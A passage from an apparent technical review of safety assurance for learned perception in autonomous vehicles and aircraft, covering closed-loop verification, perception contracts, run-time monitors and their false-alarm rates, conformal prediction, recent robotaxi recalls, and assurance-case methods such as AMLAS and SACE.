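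Engineers can leave a margin, for example by proving that the brake command is at least 5.01 m/s² when the requirement is 5. The margin covers accidental rounding if they can bound the error, but it doesn't protect against a hidden switch. Szász and colleagues suggest using fixed-point arithmetic, which rounds by a known maximum amount, to get proofs that hold for the deployed network. Engineers can also verify the program that actually runs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) examines tools that do this for ordinary code and reports that they don't scale well to large networks.

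### Closing the loop

To prove that a car will stop, engineers have to analyze the braking network and the car together, because a proof about the network's output alone doesn't cover how the car responds. This method is called closed-loop reachability analysis. The tool starts with a set of states, bounds the network's commands for that set, uses the car's physics to compute which states it could reach in the next time step, and repeats the process from the new set.

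Suppose the speed is between 14 and 15 m/s and the tool has shown that the network commands braking of between 5 and 6 m/s² for every state in the set. After 0.1 seconds the speed is between 13.4 and 14.5 m/s, so the range has widened from 1 m/s to 1.1 m/s. If the same bounds hold at every step, it will be 2 m/s wide after a second.

The real range may well have shrunk. If the network brakes at 6 m/s² at 15 m/s and at 5 m/s² at 14 m/s, the faster car slows more and the two speeds converge. The calculation did not capture this because it combined the highest speed with the weakest braking, much as interval arithmetic treated the two neurons as independent. CORA and NNV therefore describe sets of states with shapes that preserve some relationships between variables. The error still tends to accumulate over a long run, until the computed set includes a collision that cannot happen.

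To build a safety certificate, engineers train a second network whose output marks some states as safe. They then prove that every marked state satisfies the safety limits and that a system that starts in the marked set never leaves it. Run-time assurance relies on this second property, called invariance. Because it holds for any length of time, the proof doesn't need to follow the car step by step. In 2025, α,β-CROWN settled all 12 certificate problems in the competition, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six. The systems had two to six state variables, and the networks had at most about 4,000 parameters.

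A camera makes closed-loop analysis much harder, because the tool needs to know which images the vehicle could receive in each state. One set of competition problems addresses this for an aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a taxiway. The designers placed a second network in front of the controller to generate a runway image from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that represent variation in the surroundings. The combined network has four inputs instead of thousands, and six of the seven tools in 2025 solved all 60 problems. The proofs cover only the images that the generator can produce, so they don't apply to a wet taxiway if it never produces one.

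### Contracts between perception and control

Engineers can also divide the proof at the point where perception passes its output to the controller. An *assume-guarantee contract* states the conditions a component relies on and what it must deliver when those conditions hold. For the braking car, the perception contract could be "in dry weather, the reported gap is within 2 m of the true gap". The controller's contract could be "if the reported gap is within 2 m of the true gap, the car stops before the obstacle".

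At 15 m/s, a controller satisfies its contract if it brakes before the reported gap falls below 28.25 m, which is the stopping distance plus the 2 m error. The proof doesn't involve pixels, so engineers still need evidence, usually from tests, for the perception contract. Zheng and colleagues add that a perception component should report "unknown" when its assumptions fail, so that the controller doesn't treat a guess as a fact.

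Because tests give probabilities and proofs give certainties, someone has to combine the two correctly. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, present a tool for this. Engineers describe the components and their contracts, and support each contract with a proof, with simulated tests or with an explicit assumption. If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, both hold together with probability at least

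p₁ + p₂ − 1.

For example, 99% and 96% give a bound of 95%. If the pieces of evidence are independent, their confidence levels multiply, so two results at 99.9% confidence give a combined result at about 99.8%.

Their main case study is a simplified emergency braking system with a radar, a laser sensor and a camera that uses a learned model, each of which estimates the distance to the car in front. The system uses the median of the three estimates. The manufacturers guarantee that the radar is accurate if the car in front is wide enough, and that the laser is accurate if there is no rain or snow. When both conditions hold, two of the three estimates are accurate, so the median must be accurate too, however wrong the camera's estimate is. For example, if the true distance is 30 m, the radar and laser estimates are 29.5 and 30.8 m, and the camera's estimate is 80 m, the median is 30.8 m. Vin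 and colleagues proved that the median is accurate whenever two of the estimates are, using Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

Both conditions held in 35% of the simulated scenes. ScenicProver counted those scenes as passes without simulating them and used all the testing time on the other 65%. After eight hours it had shown, with 99.8% confidence, that the car keeps its distance in at least 94.59% of cases. Testing the system as a whole for the same time gave a lower bound of 91.55%, which ScenicProver exceeded within 15 minutes.

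In a second case study, a drone had to fly along a wall in wind without coming too close to the wall or the ground. The guarantees covered 53% of the scenes, and after eight hours the bound was 99.81%, against 99.61% for ordinary testing. This halves the failure rate that the evidence can't rule out, from 0.39% to 0.19%. The proofs for the braking system took a long time to write by hand, while Claude Code wrote those for the drone in a few minutes. Lean checked both sets of proofs, so a mistake by the language model could have delayed the work but not produced a false proof.

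Dividing the argument this way also lets engineers retrain the camera network without redoing the proofs about the controller and the median. They need to repeat only the tests that involve the camera.

Neither case study contains a trained perception network, so they are weaker evidence about learned perception than the field's name might suggest. The simulated "camera" outputs the true distance plus a small random error. A real camera can fail on the same object in frame after frame, and fog could cause errors in the camera and the laser at the same time.

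The bounds also apply to the simulator, and Vin and colleagues leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work. A bound of 94.59% is far below any target for emergency braking, and more testing could not have raised it above 99%, because they assumed a 99% probability that the brakes would respond as specified. They also treated the manufacturers' guarantees as certain in the calculation. If the radar were less accurate than guaranteed, the bound could be wrong, and the tests would not reveal the error because they skip the scenes in which the argument relies on the radar.

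## Can a monitor tell when a learned component is wrong?

A geofence monitor compares an aircraft's position with a boundary. A monitor for a pedestrian detector would have to compare the detector's output with the pedestrians' true positions, but the car has no source for those. If it had one, it would not need the detector. During testing, people supply the true answers by labelling images, but this is far too slow when a car has a second to brake.

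A monitor for a learned component has to infer from indirect measurements that the output is probably wrong. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 136 papers and explains that developers often use drift, a change in the distribution of inputs or outputs, as a proxy for accuracy when they can't measure accuracy itself.

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) sorts monitors by what they observe: the component's inputs, its internal activations, its outputs, or the state of the whole system. In a car, an input monitor might react to fog in the image, an activation monitor to an unusual pattern of neurons, an output monitor to a pedestrian who vanishes between two frames, and a system monitor to a wheel over the lane marking.

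### Unfamiliar inputs

The simplest input monitors measure image properties such as noise, brightness and contrast, and compare them with values from the training images. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, reports that these monitors detect sensor defects and changes in weather or light well, but miss subtler changes such as a new kind of object.

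A more ambitious method uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from the list. It works in three steps:

1. Engineers train the autoencoder on the images that they used to train the detector.
2. They measure how far the rebuilt images differ from the originals, and set a threshold above nearly all of these differences.
3. On the road, the monitor rebuilds each new image and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds the threshold.

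An autoencoder that has learned to compress images of summer streets will usually reconstruct a snowy one badly, so a monitor can use the difference between the original and the reconstruction to detect unfamiliar images. Suppose the difference averages 4 brightness levels per pixel for ordinary images, and the monitor raises an alarm above 8. A snowy street with an average difference of 15 triggers the alarm. But if the only unfamiliar thing is a child in a dinosaur costume who fills 1% of the image, even a difference of 50 levels in that area raises the average only to about 4.5, and the monitor raises no alarm.

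Ferreira and colleagues also point out that two networks trained on the same images can learn different features, so the autoencoder may perfectly rebuild an image that the detector gets wrong.

### Activation patterns

An activation monitor observes the neurons in a chosen layer of the network. A ReLU neuron outputs either zero or a positive number, so the monitor can record each one as off or on. Engineers run the training images through the network and store the patterns that occur for each label. On the road, the monitor checks whether the current pattern is among those stored for the label the network has just given.

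For example, "pedestrian" images might produce only the patterns 1011 and 1001 in a layer of four neurons. The monitor stores these patterns and raises an alarm if a new image is labelled "pedestrian" but produces 0110. Realistic layers are much larger, and even 40 neurons have about a trillion possible patterns, so many correctly labelled images will produce a pattern the monitor has not stored. Engineers can set the monitor to accept any pattern that differs from a stored one in only one or two neurons, which reduces false alarms but lets more errors through.

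Unlike an input monitor, this kind of monitor can reveal weaknesses specific to the network. However, Ferreira and colleagues found that results vary widely with the dataset and the layer, and that researchers have no agreed guidelines for choosing a layer. The method also requires access to the network's internals. Companies that assemble autonomous systems often buy learned components from other developers (*System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, 2024) and may not get that access.

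### Outputs and other sensors

Disagreement between several networks trained for the same task is a better sign of error than the confidence score that most classifiers attach to their answers, because a network can give a wrong answer with a high score. However, using several networks takes more computing, and they may all have the same gap in their training data.

Consistency checks compare a learned component's outputs with known facts about the world. Pedestrians don't vanish and reappear, so a monitor can raise an alarm when a detected object flickers from frame to frame. This check can't reveal a pedestrian whom the detector misses in every frame.

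An independent sensor can help a monitor detect a learned component's errors. For example, a monitor might check a camera network against lidar, which returns a cloud of points with measured positions. The monitor discards the points on the road surface, groups the rest into clusters, and calculates where each cluster would appear in the camera image. If a cluster 1.5 m tall falls in an area that the network has labelled "empty road", at least one of the two results is wrong, and the monitor raises an alarm without needing to identify the object.

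Ferreira and colleagues consider comparisons of this kind very powerful for tasks that involve geometry. Such comparisons don't help when the question is purely about meaning. For example, a laser can measure a road sign's size and distance but can't confirm that the number on it is 30.

A known shape can sometimes replace a second sensor. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts a technique that GPS receivers use to detect a faulty satellite signal. A neural network locates features of the runway in the camera image and gives an uncertainty for each. The system then checks whether these positions fit the runway's known shape. For example, if three corners of the runway fit one position of the aircraft, but the fourth is 40 pixels from where it should be with a stated uncertainty of 3 pixels, something is wrong. An error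 that moves all four corners together could go undetected, because the result can look like the same runway seen from a slightly different position.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

Most research on monitoring neural networks concerns unfamiliar inputs, called *out-of-distribution* inputs. Guérin and co-authors argued in 2023 that this is the wrong target, because a network often handles unfamiliar images correctly and gets some familiar ones wrong. Ferreira and colleagues, a group that includes several of the same researchers, repeat the argument. They recommend judging a monitor by how well it detects the network's wrong answers.

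Suppose a detector processes 1,000 images, of which 100 are unfamiliar. It gets 20 of these wrong, along with 30 of the 900 familiar ones. A monitor that flagged every unfamiliar image and no others would score perfectly on a test of detecting unfamiliarity, but 80 of its 100 alarms would be on correct answers, and it would miss 30 of the 50 errors.

Experiments support this. A 2021 benchmark cited in the survey tested whether monitors built to detect unfamiliar inputs could detect actual errors. Most raised many false alarms and missed many errors, and several performed much worse than in the papers that introduced them.

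Li and colleagues argued in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that monitors based on a classifier's confidence or internal features can't reliably detect even unfamiliar inputs. A network trained to tell cats from dogs learns only the features that separate the two, and a picture of an aeroplane may happen to have the features of a cat. The network then gives a confident answer, and its activations may look normal.

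Detecting unfamiliar inputs is still useful despite these criticisms. If a dog runs across the road and the network has no label for dogs, any label it gives will be wrong, so here unfamiliarity does imply error. Even when the network's answer is right, an unfamiliar input means the test results may not apply. A network that has never been tested in snow may work well in it, but the engineers have no evidence that it does, and an operator could reasonably want to be told that.

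A monitor can also learn to predict errors directly. In *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning Components*, Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) create such monitors from deliberately degraded data. For a speed-sign reader, engineers could blur and darken labelled images, run the sign reader on them, and record which ones it misreads. They would then train a second network to predict from an image how risky the sign reader's answer is. On the road, the second network runs alongside the sign reader and needs no labels, because they are only needed for training.

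Vardal and colleagues tested their method on public collections of speed-sign images and describe the experiments as initial. The method rightly learns from errors rather than from unfamiliarity. Its weakness is the choice of degradations, since a monitor that has learned from blurred and darkened signs may not react to a sign half covered by a sticker.

### A threshold with a guarantee

Most of these monitors compute a score that needs an upper threshold. *Conformal prediction* sets the threshold from data with a guaranteed error rate. Lindemann and colleagues used it to correct margin forecasts in run-time verification.

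Suppose a network uses a camera image to estimate the distance to the car in front, and the engineers want a range around the estimate that contains the true distance at least 99% of the time.

1. They collect 999 images that played no part in training and measure the true distance for each.
2. For each image, they calculate a score, the difference between the network's estimate and the true distance.
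3. They sort the scores and take the 990th smallest as the threshold. Say it is 1.8 m.
4. On the road, they treat the true distance as lying within 1.8 m of each new estimate.

The guarantee follows from counting. If the new case comes from the same conditions as the 999 calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined order. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the ten highest places, which has a probability of 10/1,000, or 1%. In general, with n calibration cases and an error target α, the threshold is the kth smallest score, where

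k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

Here that is 1,000 × 0.99 = 990. The argument doesn't depend on how the network works or how good it is, although a bad network produces a wider range.

Engineers can use the same method to detect unfamiliar inputs. *Assurance Monitoring in Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* describes monitors that use it to measure how much each new sensor input differs from the training data, and reports trials on airport images, driving data and an underwater vehicle. If the score is an autoencoder's reconstruction error, setting the alarm threshold at the 990th smallest of 999 scores gives a monitor that raises an alarm on at most 1% of ordinary images. This limit on false alarms doesn't guarantee that the monitor will catch any particular share of errors.

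The guarantee for the distance estimate is also weaker than it looks, because the 1% failure rate is an average over all conditions. Suppose 2% of driving is in snow. The range could fail in 40% of snowy cases and 0.2% of the rest, with an overall failure rate still just under 1%. In a week when half the driving is in snow, the same range would fail about 20% of the time. The guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the calibration cases, so it breaks under distribution shift, and the method itself does not detect the shift.

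The 1% is also an average over all the sets of 999 cases that the engineers might have collected. For any one set, the true failure rate will usually lie between about 0.5% and 1.7%. As in testing, consecutive frames from one drive don't count as separate cases.

### A million frames

Even a monitor with good scores can be almost useless if errors are rare. Suppose a detector makes an error in one frame out of 10,000. The monitor catches 95% of errors and raises a false alarm on 1% of correct frames. In a million frames:

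| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector wrong | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Detector right | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms (0.94%) are real. At ten frames a second, a million frames take about 28 hours, so the monitor raises a false alarm every ten seconds on average. If the car braked at every alarm, it would be unusable and would endanger the drivers behind it.

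For half of its alarms to be real, the monitor could raise no more than about one false alarm in 10,500 correct frames. Research papers seldom test monitors at false-alarm rates close to this. One standard measure in Ferreira and colleagues' survey is the share of errors a monitor catches when it is set to accept 95% of valid inputs. At ten frames a second, that setting would produce 1,800 false alarms an hour.

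If the detector improves but the monitor stays the same, a smaller share of alarms are real, so a response to any single alarm is less likely to be justified. For example, if retraining cuts the detector's errors to one in 100,000 frames, the monitor still catches 95% of them, but fewer than one alarm in 1,000 is real.

### Waiting for more evidence

A persistence filter passes on an alarm only if the monitor raises it in several frames in a row. If false alarms were independent, requiring three in a row would reduce them from 9,999 to about one per million frames. Real errors tend to last longer. If the 100 wrong frames came in ten runs of ten, the filter would catch nearly all ten runs, and about ten of every eleven alarms would be real.

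But false alarms tend to come in runs, as misses do. If each false alarm has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the 9,999 false alarms come in about 1,000 runs, and 81% of those runs last at least three frames. The filter passes on about 810 false alarms and ten real ones, so only 1.2% of the alarms it passes on are real. How much a filter helps therefore depends mostly on how false alarms cluster, which engineers can measure from recorded drives before they rely on the filter.

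The filter also delays braking. Waiting for a third frame adds 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 15 m/s travels 3 m, so its stopping distance rises from 26.25 m to 29.25 m. A filter that waits for ten frames adds 0.9 seconds and raises the stopping distance to 39.75 m. If the pedestrian steps out 35 m ahead, the car with the ten-frame filter can't stop in time, however accurate its alarms are.

A second monitor of a different kind may filter out false alarms without this delay. If both monitors have the same rates as before and their mistakes are independent, requiring both to raise an alarm catches 90 of the 100 errors and leaves about 100 false alarms, so nearly half of the alarms are real. This independence is again doubtful, since fog can confuse a camera and a lidar at the same time. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) argues that monitoring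 methods developed in separate research communities, so each method covers only part of the risk. It proposes a common framework and tries it on an aircraft that lands using a camera.

A monitor can also intervene less often if it uses context. An error in a frame with nobody near the road rarely matters, and *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* argues that a monitor must consider conditions such as the weather and the paths of nearby vehicles. If a mistake could cause harm in only 2% of frames and the monitor brakes the car only in those, the false alarms in the example fall from 360 an hour to about 7. The proportion of alarms that are real stays at 0.94% if errors are spread evenly over all frames.

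### Keeping an aircraft on the taxiway

In a project funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency, Collins Aerospace built monitors around a neural network that steers an aircraft on the ground. The network uses camera images to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline. Collins Aerospace says the project used a Boeing test platform called Deep Taxi.

Cofer, who led the work, describes three monitors that estimate the same distance without a neural network. The preferred one adds up velocity readings from GPS. Another finds the painted line with conventional image processing. It takes over when GPS is missing or less accurate, and occasionally corrects the GPS monitor's position. An inertial monitor, which adds up accelerations, is the last resort because its errors grow quickly. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² becomes a position error of 4.5 m after 30 seconds.

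A selector always uses the monitor with the highest confidence, and a second program turns that monitor's estimate into one of three commands. NORMAL leaves the network in control. SLOW reduces speed, which shortens the stopping distance and gives both the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates. HALT stops the aircraft. The command depends on where the aircraft is now and where it would stop if it braked. Suppose the aircraft taxis at 10 m/s, heads 6 degrees away from the line, and brakes at 2 m/s². It needs 25 m to stop and drifts 2.6 m sideways in that distance. At 5 m/s it drifts less than 0.7 m.

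The design also includes an unfamiliar-input monitor, which checks whether the camera images resemble the training data. It is used only to help the aircraft resume normal taxiing after a temporary SLOW or HALT. The monitors that can stop the aircraft measure its position without evaluating the network's estimates. They don't intervene if those estimates are absurd but the aircraft stays near the line.

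To test the design, the team deliberately trained two versions of the network badly, one only on morning images and the other only on afternoon images. They ran the first at four in the afternoon and the second at noon. The network behaved unsafely without the monitors. When the monitors were running, the system intervened, and Ferreira and colleagues report that the monitors prevented every runway departure the network would have caused in the experimental data.

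Cofer's account doesn't give the number of runs, so the result can't be used to estimate a failure rate. The fault also favoured the design, because changing shadows can mislead a camera network but don't affect GPS. Still, the experiment shows that engineers can contain a badly trained network without understanding what is wrong with it. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann at NASA, combines monitoring with statistical analysis for the same kind of task. They aim to meet European guidelines for certifying learned components.

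### Flood water and smoke

Two recalls in 2026 involved driverless cars that drove into conditions they should have avoided. Neither recall shows that a learned component was at fault.

According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit on 20 April 2026. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and drove on. The car was swept into a creek in San Antonio, and crews recovered it four days later, according to a local newspaper report cited in WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026). Another empty Waymo car had to be pulled from high water in the city on 4 April.

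The software detected the danger, so a more accurate detector might not have changed the outcome. The weakness was in how the software responded to an uncertain detection. Slowing down makes sense if it gives the software time to find out more, as in the taxiing design, but the car has to stop if the doubt remains. On a wet road that allows braking at 4 m/s², a car needs about 49 m to stop from 40 mph and about 15 m from 20 mph. If a car has slowed to 20 mph and its software still hasn't determined the water's depth by the time the car is 15 m from the edge, it should brake. Waymo's report doesn't give a cause, so it is unclear whether the software lacked such a rule or classified the water as passable.

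The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. On the day of the incident, Waymo narrowed the cars' operating domain with weather-related controls and map changes to keep them away from flooded roads. This relies on forecasts and on knowing which roads flood, which is much easier than judging the depth of water from a moving car. Waymo was still working on a permanent fix when the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) appeared in May.

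The other recall came from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. On 20 June 2026, one of its empty cars encountered heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026). Zoox recalled its fleet of 105 cars in July. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes the defect as software that may not detect and respond to heavy smoke in certain situations.

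Simple input monitors detect smoke well because it lowers the contrast of the whole image. A contrast check would also react to fog and glare, which may be acceptable if the car responds by slowing down. But at a fire scene, a car that reacts to smoke by stopping in the lane could block a fire engine, so detecting the smoke would solve only part of the problem.

### Can the monitor be simpler than what it checks?

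Run-time assurance is worthwhile when the monitor and backup are simple enough to verify thoroughly. Cofer himself questions whether engineers can define a monitor that is easier to verify than the learned component it checks. If a monitor needs a neural network to check whether another network has recognised a pedestrian, engineers have a second network without a specification.

Ferreira and colleagues explain why simple monitors are often inadequate for perception. Their example is an emergency brake that should stop for pedestrians and slow slightly for moving vehicles. A laser can't tell the two apart, so a monitor based on it would have to stop the car for everything. Raw camera pixels contain the difference, but no simple rule extracts it. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) explains that a monitor can work as an alarm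 for violations when a system has a written specification. If engineers have only samples, the monitor has to predict from them whether the current input is safe, and that prediction can be wrong.

The taxiing design is the best counterexample. Its network has the hard task of estimating position from an image, but the same position can be calculated from GPS with simple arithmetic. The runway check and the lidar comparison also use short formulas that engineers can verify by conventional means. In each case, the monitor is simpler than the learned component because its task is easier. Detecting something solid in an area labelled as empty road is much easier than identifying the object and predicting what it will do next.

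A simpler check can still be the wrong one for safety. A monitor that stops the car for any solid object will stop it for a plastic bag, and one that ignores everything under 50 cm tall will miss a person lying on the road. The flood case is difficult for the same reason, because the water's flat surface looks much like a road in laser data, but the danger depends on the water's depth.

A learned monitor may be worth having even if nobody can verify it to the usual standard. If it catches 95% of a detector's errors, the rate of unnoticed errors in the example falls from one in 10,000 frames to one in 200,000. But the 95% figure has to come from tests, which have the same problems as tests of the detector. If both networks learned from the same images, they may both fail on the same pedestrian, and the monitor would catch far fewer than 95% of the errors that matter. As with separately written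 programs, engineers therefore can't multiply the two error rates without evidence of how often the networks fail together.

Practitioners seem wary of relying on monitors. In interviews for *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023), they said they struggled to find conditions to check because they couldn't break a network into parts and work out how each might fail. They also said that leaving safety entirely to monitors is not a good solution, and one said that safety comes from the combination of component and monitor.

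That seems right for perception in open traffic. When safety depends on a physical quantity that a second source can measure, a simple monitor can support most of the safety argument, and engineers can treat the network as untrusted. But when safety depends on what an object is, no one has yet shown a monitor that is both simple and selective enough to use, so the argument still depends on evidence that the learned component rarely errs. A simple backup controller has the same difficulty, because it has to perceive the roadside to steer a car there. Ferreira and colleagues observe that designers usually resort to handing control to a human or braking hard, which can be dangerous on a motorway.

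## How is the evidence combined, and what do regulators accept?

No single test, proof or monitor can show that a car with learned perception is in a safe state, so engineers have to combine several kinds of partial evidence. They usually do this in an *assurance case*, a structured argument for a safety claim. Regulators in nuclear power and air traffic control require such cases, and some AI developers have begun to write them for their most capable models.

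A *claim* is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the car can stop before the obstacle". *Evidence* is a fact about the system, such as a test result or a log, and an *argument* is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. An *assumption* is a claim that engineers accept without support. A *defeater* is a reason the argument might fail. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), of the British safety consultancy Adelard, distinguish two kinds. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as a test in which the car hit the obstacle. An *undercutting* defeater is only a reason to doubt the claim, such as the fact that every brake test used new pads.

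### A case for the braking car

Suppose the top claim is "the car is in a safe state now". It follows from five narrower claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption still unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| The boundary is in the right place | Proof of the stopping formula; brake tests on dry and wet roads | The road is no more slippery than the test track |
| The assessed configuration is running | Hash checks; tests of the whole release | The components don't interact in some untested way |
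| The state estimate is accurate | Sensor tests; detector tests on labelled images; a monitor that compares camera and lidar | Every obstacle shows up in at least one sensor's data |
| The state is inside the boundary | Monitor record: gap 41 m, speed 15 m/s, margin 14.75 m | None beyond those above |
| An available action can keep it there | Brake self-test; fault injection; proof that the monitor triggers braking in time | The brakes still work as they did in the self-test |

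The proofs support only small parts of this case. John Rushby, a computer scientist at the Californian research institute SRI, treats a formal proof as one item of evidence among others. The other evidence has to show, for example, that the version engineers verified is the one in use. He would also judge evidence and reasoning by different standards. How strongly a brake test supports a claim about brakes depends on what people can know about the world. The step from the five claims to the top one should be deductive, meaning that if the five are true, the top one must be too.

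A defeater can show where the case needs work. The stopping formula assumes a stationary obstacle, but a cyclist might be riding towards the car at 3 m/s. The car takes 3 seconds to stop from 15 m/s. The cyclist covers 9 m in that time, so the boundary should be 35.25 m instead of 26.25 m. Engineers could enlarge the boundary, measure the obstacle's speed, or limit the claim to roads without oncoming cyclists.

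The system can check some unsupported assumptions while it runs. For example, the car can estimate grip from wheel slip and slow down when the road is slippery. But it cannot check for an obstacle that all its sensors miss, so the assumption that they will detect obstacles has to rest on tests done beforehand.

### AMLAS, for the learned component

Much of the third claim depends on the pedestrian detector, which needs an argument of its own. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, present a method called AMLAS, developed at the University of York. It has six stages, which they illustrate with a detector for stop signs:

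1. *Scoping.* Engineers work out what the vehicle needs from the detector. In the example, it must find a stop sign in 95% of frames when one is within 80 m, report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of frames, and place signs within 1.2 m of their true position. The evidence is a set of safety requirements with a description of the system and its surroundings.
2. *Requirements.* They translate these needs into measures used in machine learning. Here the detector must reach a mean average precision of 0.90, a score that combines missed signs, false detections and errors of position, and must keep it in rain, fog and glare. Experts or simulations check the translation.
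3. *Data.* They show that the images are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. The example images came from Germany, so engineers remove signs that British roads don't have, and add synthetic images of heavy rain. This stage yields three separate datasets, a log of how engineers made them, and validation results.
4. *Learning.* They train many candidate networks, record the reasons for each design decision, and choose one using internal test data.
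5. *Verification.* They test the chosen network on deliberately difficult images that its developers have not used, and add formal proofs where they can. For instance, they increase the fog until the score drops below 0.90.
6. *Deployment.* They show that the detector still meets its safety requirements as part of the vehicle.

The translation in stage 2 looks like the weakest step. Because one score stands for three requirements, a detector could make up for missed signs with very accurate positions. Paterson and colleagues require engineers to justify the threshold, but this could be difficult.

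The stage 1 figures are also per-frame rates, so they don't show how often the detector misses the same sign in every frame. AMLAS doesn't establish whether 95% is enough, but it requires engineers to write down how they arrived at the number, so a reviewer can challenge their reasoning.

AMLAS applies mainly to components that engineers train on labelled examples before deployment, and not to large language models. The fog example shows how to use AMLAS, but its results are illustrative and are not evidence that the method makes detectors safer.

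### SACE, for the whole system

SACE, York's companion method, covers the whole vehicle and uses AMLAS for its learned components. Hawkins and colleagues issued version 1.1 of SACE in July 2026, mainly to revise its eighth and final stage, verification. They advise using formal proof cautiously for autonomous systems and always together with testing.

SACE is most detailed on the limits of the operating domain. Engineers must show that the system detects a limit when approaching it from inside, crossing it, approaching it from outside, and re-entering the domain. For each case, they examine what would happen if the system detected the limit too early, too late or by mistake, or switched back and forth.

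Sensors often can't measure the limit directly. A car approved for rain up to a certain intensity might instead use the fast setting of its automatic wipers, provided the wipers reach that setting before the rain reaches the limit. A drone approved for winds below 15 km/h might treat 12 km/h as its limit to allow for measurement error.

The system also needs a strategy for when it is outside its limits. Handing control to a human is one option, but Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers took around 35 seconds to steer steadily after taking over. A car at 15 m/s travels 525 m in that time.

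SACE requires a run-time monitor only where the safety requirements call for one. The monitor should be independent of the components it checks, and it can also record gradual trends, such as worsening performance, that may precede a failure. Hawkins and colleagues consider defining the monitor's bounds correctly one of the biggest challenges. They allow the monitor to use the same inputs as the component, but this weakens its independence because a dirty camera lens, for example, would degrade the input to both.

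### Adelard's template for a safety monitor

Bloomfield and colleagues say engineers must analyse shared inputs as a possible cause of joint failure. They provide a template safety argument for a learned sensor protected by a monitor. Its main claim is that the sensor, a set of guards and a recovery action together have the required safety property.

An *environment guard* checks whether the sensor can handle the current conditions. It addresses the objective, set by the Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a British professional group, that autonomous systems tolerate inputs inconsistent with their training. A *behaviour guard* checks that inputs and outputs stay within known bounds. A *health guard* checks the neural network itself for signs of trouble. One version makes small changes to the most influential parts of an image and counts how often the network's answer stays the same. If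 60 of 100 altered images still get the label "pedestrian", the confidence is 60%. This guard can't replace an environment guard, because a network may give the same wrong answer to every version of an unfamiliar image.

Bloomfield and colleagues keep learned components out of the guards in their example so that engineers can verify the guards with conventional methods, but simple rules leave much of perception unchecked.

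Most of the difficulty is in the claim that the parts work in combination. Evidence that each guard does its job doesn't show that together they catch enough of the sensor's errors and trigger the recovery in time. In workshops with outside experts, Bloomfield and colleagues collected defeaters for this claim, including these:

- The guards take too long to complete their checks. Engineers can simplify them.
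- The guards react too readily, and the interventions themselves become dangerous. Engineers have to weigh false alarms against missed errors for the whole vehicle.
- The sensor and the guards fail together, because both rely on GPS or find the same situations hard. Engineers can use a different type of input or a separate computer, or accept some dependence and lower their confidence to match.
- The sensor changes after an update, or the surroundings change, and the monitor is out of date.

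The template describes confidence in words rather than numbers. A team can use it as a reminder to ask whether the guards and the sensor fail together, but still has to measure how often they do.

### Keeping the case up to date

An assurance case can lose its support even when its text hasn't changed. Rushby gives the example of the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing designed MCAS to push the nose down only when both the wing's angle to the air and the g-force were high. It later removed the g-force condition, so a single faulty angle sensor could trigger MCAS in routine flight, and two crashes followed. As far as Rushby could tell, the software did what its requirements specified. Any safety argument that relied on both conditions failed when Boeing removed one of them.

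Run-time evidence can update a case by checking an assumption, such as the grip of the road, or revising an estimate, such as the number of pedestrians missed per thousand. It can also reveal a defeater that nobody had thought of, as when a car drives past a school bus.

Engineers can also extend a claim step by step as a system gains experience in service. According to Rushby, conservative Bayesian inference implies that if they are 90% confident that a system has no faults, and it has run for m hours without failing, they can be reasonably confident that it will run for about 10m more without failing. Each step multiplies the total by about 11, so six steps after 1,000 hours of testing would take a fleet past a billion hours. Rushby considers this the best explanation of how aircraft certification works in practice. The approach requires every step to be free of failures and the software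 to stay the same, so it suits an airliner much better than a robotaxi.

In principle, software can do much of the updating. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of how organisations monitor and document learned models in use. Some of the studies describe designs in which a program compares monitoring results with written rules and blocks a new model that breaks them. But the studies rarely connected run-time signals to the records of a model's data and training, the people responsible for it, and the evidence a regulator needs. Few tested their designs in realistic production settings.

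### CUBICS, a separate estimate for each situation

One estimate that needs regular updating is how often a learned component gets the right answer. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the operating domain into situations, such as "rain at night", and count successes and failures in each. After r successes in n trials, their estimate of the success rate and its uncertainty are

(r + 1)/(n + 2) and 2/(n + 2).

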